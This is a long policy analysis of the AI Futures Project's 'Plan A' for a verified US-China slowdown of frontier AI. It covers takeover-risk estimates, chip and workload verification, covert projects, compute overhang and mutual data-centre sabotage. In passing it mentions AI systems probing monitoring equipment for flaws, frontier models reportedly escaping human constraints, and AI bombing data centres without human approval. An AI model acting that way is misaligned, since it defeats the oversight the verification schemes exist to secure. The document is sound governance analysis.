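The group doesn't expect these years to feel slow. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute seriously doubts such growth is realistic. The safety argument doesn't depend on fast growth, but lower growth would weaken one of the plan's main attractions, that people would enjoy much of what AI can offer while they waited.

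The timing is a bigger problem. In the scenario, the deal comes a year before AI would otherwise automate AI research. Since November, the AI Futures Project has expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a deal in 2029 would probably be too late. The two governments would have to agree almost immediately, or the United States would have to slow down first and negotiate afterwards.

### How likely the group thinks it is

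Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. The table gives his estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, assuming somebody attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the six writers give for each plan actually happening.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
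|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company burns some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

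All five think Plan D is the most likely. Larsen gives it 50%, and the others between 25% and 30%. In the interview, Kokotajlo gives Plan A a slightly higher range, 5–20%, but that includes anything similar to it.

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The table suggests that delay isn't the only thing that matters, because Plan C takes only about a month longer than Plan D but raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points. Presumably Lifland also expects a company that is willing to use up its lead to be more careful in other ways.

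The group also disagrees about how much a deal would help. Individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, but from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. Moving from the race to the deal therefore raises Kokotajlo's estimate by at least 60 percentage points and Greenblatt's by at most 26. Both gains are large, but someone more optimistic than Greenblatt might reasonably decide that the deal is not worth its drawbacks.

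### A lasting halt

Plan S goes further than Plan A by stopping frontier development indefinitely. The two governments agree on a worldwide moratorium and ban research into better algorithms. Existing models keep running, and customers can use them about twice as much because chips once needed for training can now run the models. Researchers lose interest in a field that has become taboo, and progress falls to a tenth of its former pace or less.

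The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a halt and thinks it might even be better than its own proposal, Plan A. It still prefers Plan A because it expects that a halt would collapse within a decade or so, and that developers would then resume racing with less safety research to draw on because they would have had only weaker models to study.

The choice depends on how long a deal could last and how much researchers can learn from stronger models. The case for Plan S is stronger if the two countries could keep a halt going for decades, or if AI at the level of top experts is already too dangerous to use for alignment research. Plan S is also simpler. Officials who understand little about AI could probably enforce a ban, but they might badly misjudge which training methods to allow.

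### Holding back chips instead of methods

Plan A lets the world's stock of chips keep growing, which creates a huge compute overhang. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates how much this would speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal failed. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times as fast, so it would be 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and roughly 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

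Davidson would instead start by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting capability rise slowly through better methods. This would keep the overhang small and leave room to change course. If better methods proved too dangerous, the governments could permit more chips, though building them would take a while. Under Plan A, a similar reversal would mean destroying data centres and factories that had become enormously valuable.

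His alternative has two serious drawbacks. Methods leak more easily than chips, which helps anyone running a covert project. Larger models may also be safer than more efficient ones, because developers could keep the larger models reasoning in words that people can read, while the more efficient ones might reason in a form that nobody can follow. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer and thinks the AI Futures Project isn't sure either. His approach makes more sense if the main concern is that the deal won't last, while Plan A makes more sense if unreadable models or hidden projects are the greater worry.

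### If there is no deal

America could slow down alone. Since publishing the scenario, the AI Futures Project has moved towards favouring this as a first step, and in August it suggested rules that Congress could adopt without China. One would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can inspect, leaving about 5% for everything else. Another would bar companies from automating research with their newest models, for example by limiting that work to models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

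On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies spend around half their compute on AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to about 10%. That fivefold cut would slow research to about 45% of its former speed, by the square-root rule from Parrack's estimate.

Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. If an American slowdown would slow China as much as he expects, this is the best place to start, because it doesn't have to wait for a negotiation, but it is much weaker if most Chinese progress is homegrown. In the table, Plan C+ adds only about six months compared with a race, so on Lifland's figures it can't replace a deal.

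Plan B would suit someone who thinks that China will never agree and that sabotage won't lead to war. The AI Futures Project considers even a well-executed Plan B significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S. It also fears that a government would carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown.

### Why China might accept

A country losing a race has good reason to accept an enforced tie. In the scenario, Chinese leaders also worry about lost jobs, social upheaval and rogue superintelligence, and about what America might do to them if it built superintelligence first.

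The deal would also make China much stronger relative to America. In Davidson's figures, America has 80% of the world's compute before the deal, China has 8% and everyone else has 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. America's compute advantage over China falls from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. Chinese companies can also read every American method.

China wouldn't benefit equally in every respect. In the scenario, each American adult receives a dividend of $45,000 in 2032, funded by fees on compute and robots, while people outside the United States receive an average of $1,200. The group calls this a concession to political reality, but Chinese leaders might see it as a reason to ask for more.

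They might also refuse if they expect to catch up anyway. The AI Futures Project assumes that America's lead will be growing by 2029, but China's lag has shown no clear trend since early 2025. A government that believes it is a steady few months behind has less reason to fear the race than one that believes it is falling further behind each year.

### Why the leader might refuse

Davidson's other main objection is that the agreement would shift relative power from America to China. If the deal broke down and a race began, China would be in a much stronger position to win it than it is today. If the two countries destroyed each other's data centres first, America would regain most of its advantage in compute, but China would still know the methods and would probably have caught up in chipmaking. Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He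 still believes that Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, but he would like a version that keeps more of the present balance of power.

The AI Futures Project accepts that American companies would also make far less profit than in a race, because they would have to publish their methods, so they would probably lobby against the deal. Inspection is another obstacle. In the group's story of Plan C, talks fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and America won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

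Kokotajlo replies that America has more to gain from restraint than it had with nuclear weapons. He thinks superintelligence could turn on America or let a president become a dictator, neither of which was a realistic danger with nuclear weapons. He compares an agreement with China to the Second World War alliance with the Soviet Union, in which officials of two hostile powers planned together constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. On this view, the United States and China would need hundreds of officials in daily contact, and that contact would matter more than a signed treaty.

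A rough calculation shows how the size of the lead affects both sides. Suppose each country values a safe win at 1, a tie at 0.6, a loss to a rival that keeps control of its AI at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0. If a country has a chance *p* of winning and the race carries a risk *q* of catastrophe, racing is worth (1 − *q*)(0.2 + 0.8*p*). A deal that leads to a tie but still carries a 10% risk of catastrophe is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54.

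With these invented values, a country that is 90% sure of winning should accept the deal only if it thinks *q* is above 41%. At 60%, the threshold falls to 21%. A country with a 40% chance of winning should accept even if it thinks the race is perfectly safe. So the growing American lead that is supposed to persuade China to negotiate in 2029 would also make America less willing to agree. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that America is wise. In reality, American leaders would probably have to become much more worried about losing control of their own AI before they accepted the deal.

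### Krier's criticism and the reply

Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, finds the plan's politics deeply naive. He complains that the group never properly explains why China would agree, beyond claiming that the deal would fix everything. He asks what happens to Taiwan, and whether the group understands how the Chinese state works if it expects the Chinese public to see what regulators are doing. He also fears that governments would abuse the system for monitoring data centres, because he thinks states have so far caused worse horrors than companies.

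In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues that China would agree mostly because the status quo is terrible for it and will get worse if America stays ahead. On state power, the group replies that the American government can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls, and that publishing the research would let everyone else see what the government already can. It also rejects Krier's description of the plan as central planning, because companies would still develop the AI and would have about ten more years to learn from their mistakes. The group later softened the reply's tone and withdrew two of its claims.

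The answer about state power works fairly well for America but less well for China, where the public has few ways to act on what it learns. The group's answer on China's motives also leaves out Taiwan. Taiwan's factories make many of the world's advanced chips, so the two governments can't jointly control the chip supply without some understanding about the island.

### What the two governments have agreed

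Trump and Xi visited each other within six months in 2026, and their main results on AI came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). They also agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (KSL, *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*).

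Trump and Xi did not agree at their summit to slow down AI development. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". On regulating advanced AI, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

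By October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' meeting planned for Shenzhen in November, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He presented this as cooperation alongside continued competition. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later it was still unclear who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

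Shared testing practices could eventually help the two countries agree on a limit on AI capability, and the channel might keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But these announcements don't require either country to declare its chips or delay a training run, which are the first two steps of Plan A.

### What China says officially, and what its commentators say

China's official statements favour cooperation and control, but not a slowdown. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for the two countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as 凤凰网 reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such rules would give Chinese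 regulators some of the powers needed to carry out a deal. But the foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering.

That November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, took a much more alarmed tone. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it is good evidence that people close to power can now take the danger seriously in public.

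Other Chinese commentators see the talk of slowing down as a trick. The experts Qi cited in the *Global Times*, for example, read it as an attempt to contain China, though their opinions aren't government policy. Their suspicion is understandable, since many American supporters of pacing, including Amodei, also want tighter chip controls on China. America could address this suspicion better by slowing its own companies first, in a way China could check, than by offering more assurances.

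## Detecting violations and keeping an agreement alive for years

If the United States slowed its own companies first, China would still need a way to check that it had. At the end of 2026, neither country could check the other's AI research while the data centres kept running. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again. A pause could therefore start before those tools exist, but it would cost far more because companies couldn't keep serving their customers.

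### Finding the chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies have enough compute for frontier work. It lists the amount, location and use of that compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

The search would start with sales records. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so their customer lists show where most chips went. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips from these records. Rodriguez and Cox report a similar estimate from Kokotajlo, that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

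Satellites and electricity records can help find undeclared sites. An Nvidia H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, so half a million of them need about 700 megawatts, more than half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more work per watt, but a site of that size would still need power and cooling systems that are hard to disguise.

Satellite images can show that a data centre is running but not what it is computing. An inspector standing next to the machines can't tell either, because the same chips train new models and run old ones.

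### Checking what the chips do

The simplest method is to audit a company's own records. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job with its chip-hours, user, model and data, so that auditors can add up how much compute goes into making models more capable. They don't think basic logs could hold up against a company trying to cheat, but they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of total compute, a company with a 15% cap on research could be using 21%.

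Rival states would want stronger evidence than a company's logs, and the leading designs get it from the cables between the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describe essentially the same procedure:

1. Devices called network taps record the traffic between chips.
2. The owner keeps the recordings and gives the inspectors only a signed hash of each, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the recording.
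3. Later, the inspectors pick recordings at random. The owner has to produce them, and the hashes prove that they are the originals.
4. A sealed computer with no outside connection repeats the calculation and reports only what the two sides agreed in advance, such as whether the chips were running an approved model.

The inspectors never see customers' data or the company's methods. They also don't have to check many recordings. If 1% of the recordings contain forbidden work, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If a cheat kept the forbidden work to 0.01% of recordings, the inspectors would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance.

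Each side also has to trust the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps that use passive splitters, which divert part of the light in an optical fibre and contain no processor that either side could have tampered with. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests that the owner could put a second tap on the inspectors' device to see everything it sends out.

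Checks that chips run only approved models would be enough to verify a pause. Pacing also requires checks on training, because some training continues. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns that researchers may be neglecting training checks because they are harder to build. There are good reasons to build the easier checks first, as the AI Futures Project recommends. But until training checks work, a verified agreement could stop development more easily than it could slow it.

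| Method | What it can establish | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and declarations | Who bought chips | In use for export controls, with large gaps |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are and whether they are running | Available |
| Inspectors | How many chips a site holds | Available, if the other country admits them |
| Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips | That a known program ran on private data | On sale, but not secure enough against a state |
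| Audits of usage logs | How a company divides its compute | Proposed, and weak without extra measures |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Whether chips run only approved models | Designs and early technical work |
| Checks on training runs | Whether training stays within agreed limits | Research |

Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology in the AI Futures Project's plan to take one to two years. According to the fingerprinting proposal, a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. Money isn't the obstacle either. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial hardware cost of less than $10 billion, after which monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

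The field is tiny. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes about 40 people meeting at the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. In May 2026, a broader workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew just over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). If verification tools take two more years to develop and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the tools will be late. An agreement made in 2027 would have to begin with methods that already exist.

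### Covert projects

A covert project is AI development that one party hides from the others in breach of an agreement. Its strength depends mainly on how many chips it can hide. In *AI 2040*, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 of them.

The assumption that governments can trace 98.5% of chips looks optimistic given the record of export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000 of them.

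Many of these chips are probably running in ordinary Chinese data centres, where inspectors could count them if China let the inspectors in. But American sales records wouldn't lead anyone to them. At least for chips already smuggled, the 98.5% therefore depends on inspectors having wide access inside China as well as on paperwork.

A hidden project would also be slow. In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions about the scenario, Larsen (2026) estimates that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the research compute takes about six times as long (80% range 3.5 to 8). If *k* is that factor and a covert project has 1/*g* of a leading company's research compute, its intelligence explosion takes *k*^(log₁₀ *g*) times as long.

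The table applies this formula to a leading company that has 20 million H100-equivalents for research and would need one year. Both figures are invented. The table also assumes that the covert project starts from the same methods and models.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | *k* = 3.5 | *k* = 6 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (1.5% of China's chips) | 11 years | 31 years | 54 years |
| 500,000 (the project in the scenario) | 7 years | 18 years | 28 years |
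| 3 million (1.5% of the world's chips) | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade, according to Astral Codex Ten. The two smaller projects in the table mostly fit that estimate, but the largest doesn't come close. China would have to hide almost a fifth of its chips to reach 3 million, which would be very difficult under inspection. It would be much easier without inspection, since smuggled chips already make up a larger share than that.

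Larsen says the scenario's writers had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain. One reason is that a hidden project could steal a model as capable as top human experts, and so gain a large supply of researchers without having to train them. In the scenario, training restarts in January 2030 because both governments quickly become confident that they can prevent such thefts. Larsen thinks the governments could stay paused if they weren't confident, as long as they could eventually agree on whether theft was possible.

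A hidden project is also more likely to be discovered the longer it runs. If the chance of detection is 10% a year, the chance of being detected within ten years is 65%, and at 20% a year it is 89%. These annual rates are guesses. The rate might be much higher than 20% for a project with thousands of staff and a power station's worth of electricity, and lower for one that a security service had prepared for years. In the scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring make both governments confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but nobody has built a lie detector that reliable.

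### Better methods need fewer chips

Anthropic's Kaplan put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ training operations. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 32,000 of them could do 10²⁶ in three months. The scenario's hidden project, with 500,000 H100s, could do it in about six days. An agreement made now can't realistically keep a determined state from training models like those of 2026, and could at most keep more dangerous ones out of reach.

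Enforcing an agreement gets harder as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model would need *C* chips with today's methods, a violator has *H* chips, and algorithmic progress cuts the requirement *r*-fold every year. The violator's *H* chips will be enough after ln(*C*/*H*) / ln *r* years.

As an invented example, suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁹ operations, or 32 million chips running for three months. A violator with 500,000 chips has 64 times too few. If better methods cut the number of operations needed by a factor of three each year, those chips will be enough in just under four years. With a sixfold yearly improvement, it would take a little over two years, and with a 1.3-fold improvement, almost sixteen. An agreement that controls only chips could therefore fail within a few years, even if nobody hides any more of them.

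*AI 2040* tries to slow this down by getting most of its progress from larger training runs. Regulators would also favour methods that work only at a large scale, since those are of little use to a small project. But its rule that companies publish their research works in the opposite direction. In one episode, which the AI Futures Project describes in detail, researchers think they may be able to build a model that keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data, and because of the rule everybody hears about the idea at once. It would be worth a fortune, but it would also undermine safety cases that rely on testing a model before release and greatly help any covert project.

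One reader on the AI Futures Project's launch thread wanted to ban researchers from sharing such discoveries, with security clearances and criminal penalties like those for nuclear secrets. This would delay the spread of dangerous methods. Others replied that if only the two governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other detecting it. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model was safe.

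Keeping the method secret helps most against a small group that could never have found it alone, and least against the two governments that would share it.

### The compute overhang

If the agreement in *AI 2040* failed, all the chips that it had held back from research would become available for a race.

Davidson warned in Forethought's newsletter that an intelligence explosion that would take a year if it began in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year until 2034 and about 1.6-fold a year after that, so it reaches roughly 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion five times as fast.

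The answer depends heavily on the factor of five. Larsen's central estimate is six, and the next table also shows the ends of his range. Each row starts from an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Speedup per tenfold increase in compute | Duration in 2033 | Duration in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

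The figures in hours are rough, because the calculation for 2040 takes Larsen's estimate of the effect of a single tenfold change and applies it four times in a row. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many chips are available. But even if the process took ten times as long as Davidson calculates, in 2040 it would still finish in six days, before most governments could agree on a response.

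The speedup also differs between the two countries because the agreement changes their shares of the world's compute. China's stock grows about 25,000-fold by 2040 and America's about 4,400-fold. By Davidson's rule, a Chinese breakout would then be roughly 1,200 times as fast as in 2030, and an American one about 350 times as fast.

Companies in the scenario publish new methods even when regulators ban their use, so a violator could adopt all the banned methods at once, as well as using chips held in reserve. The number of countries and companies able to do this rises during the 2030s. Each would have a reason to break the agreement first if it suspected that another was about to.

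How much the overhang matters depends on what would have happened without an agreement. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would have been 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one later can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the overhang could create a danger that the agreement was supposed to avoid.

### Destroying each other's data centres

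The AI Futures Project knew about this problem, and its remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". This resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, except that both countries agree to it and build their data centres to be easy to sabotage.

Under the deal, America's chips in Mongolia stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and China's chips in Canada need the same messages from America. A government that detects a violation stops sending the messages and destroys the other's sites. Each country keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what each had before the deal.

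Like the threat of sabotage, this deters a violator only if detection and response are fast enough. Davidson's first doubt is whether a violation would be detected in time. A delay of a few days might be too long, because the violator could copy its models and methods to another site before the bombs fell. The violator might also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but admits that people strengthening the monitoring also have to look for its flaws.

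He also doubts that the victim could destroy the data centres in time. The violator might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and be ready to fly in troops to defend the sites. As a precaution, the agreement could ban each country's forces from the region around its own data centres. If a third power such as Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within America's reach and some within China's, so America and China would also have to trust each other to destroy their shares.

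He worries most about whether the victim would go through with it. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back because it expects retaliation. By the same logic, the victim would leave the violator's data centres alone, since it would lose its own if it attacked them. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and most of the robot workforce, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the violator could quickly rebuild. China would have another reason to hesitate, because destroying everything outside storage would cut its compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

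Withholding the "continue" messages is a less drastic first step, which weakens this last doubt somewhat. A government could switch off the other side's chips for a few days while it investigated, then switch them back on if it had made a mistake. But this works only if the violator hasn't already disabled the mechanism, and a careful violator would try to do that first.

As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but also make false alarms far more dangerous. If a system checked once a day, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 31%.

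The arrangement also has to survive domestic politics. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the reason is that Canada is easy to attack. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is one of the harder parts of the problem, as long as the economics work.

### Limiting hardware first

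Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, is open to Davidson's alternative of stopping the growth of compute first and letting better methods raise capability slowly. He accepts that limiting compute would deal with the overhang and thinks it would also be easier to enforce than the group's own version. He lists an agreement to limit each country's stock of chips among the plans that might compete with Plan A. On the launch thread, one supporter guessed that heavy restrictions on compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases without trying to stop algorithmic progress.

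The main argument against halting chip production is that a covert project would keep its share of compute. In *AI 2040*, the legitimate projects' compute grows about 10,000-fold while the hidden stock stays roughly fixed, so the covert project falls ever further behind. If nobody builds new chips, a covert project with 1.5% of compute keeps that share, while the legitimate projects continue to discover better methods, which are easier to steal than chips.

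Davidson proposes that developers limit this by tightening security and favouring methods that need a lot of compute. They could also design software and chips together, so that the best software would run very badly on anything a covert project was likely to own. None of these would stop a leak completely, but they could make a leaked method much less useful.

Starting with hardware still looks like the better choice for an agreement made soon. Chip factories are few, large and visible, so the two governments could use inspectors and satellites to check a limit on construction before anyone finished building a network tap. They could allow more chips later if monitoring proved fast and reliable.

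### How long agreements last

The best precedent for a long agreement is the series of treaties that limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear weapons. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took effect in 1994 and its successor, New START, in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The limits lasted about thirty years, with a gap between the two treaties. By contrast, the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, little more than two years after it took effect, although inspectors had found Iran to be complying.

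Both agreements failed because political relations changed, and better monitoring would not have saved them. A deal made in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040 would have to survive eleven years and at least one change of American president. If the chance of collapse were 3% a year, roughly in line with the START treaties, the deal would have a 72% chance of lasting that long. At 10% a year, the chance would be 31%. In *AI 2040*, the later years are also the worst time for the deal to fail, because the overhang is largest then.

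With no inspections, the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed officially hidden for about twenty years, despite Western suspicions. The 1972 treaty that banned such weapons gave nobody the right to inspect a suspected site, and the secret programme went on to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

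AI is easier to police than biological weapons in one important respect, because frontier AI still needs rare chips and a great deal of electricity, while a biological laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine factory. AI may also be easier than nuclear weapons to inspect without exposing secrets. Inspectors who examine a warhead can learn how it works, but according to Lawfare, cryptographic methods can prove that a particular program ran on private data without revealing the data. If these methods can be made to work on a whole data centre, they would remove one of the oldest objections to inspection.

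In other respects AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. A stolen model can be copied in minutes, unlike a warhead, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. Cheating could also bring a larger reward. Under New START each side could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads, so fifty hidden ones would have changed little, but a hidden project that reached superintelligence first might gain a decisive advantage over all others.

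Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that the problems of verification make one another worse. Better analysis of a data centre's records makes it easier to catch violations, but also to work out the owner's secrets. If the owner then reveals less, more doubt remains, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks. Daley therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which each country declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. This would reduce the fear of a surprise, though it would not slow anyone down.

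Governments also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, instruments couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so policing a complete test ban required inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. The United States and China could make a similar compromise by limiting new data centres and the largest training runs, which they can already observe fairly well, and leaving out smaller experiments. But much of the progress of 2026 came from reinforcement learning and better methods, so the next dangerous model might come from the experiments they left out.
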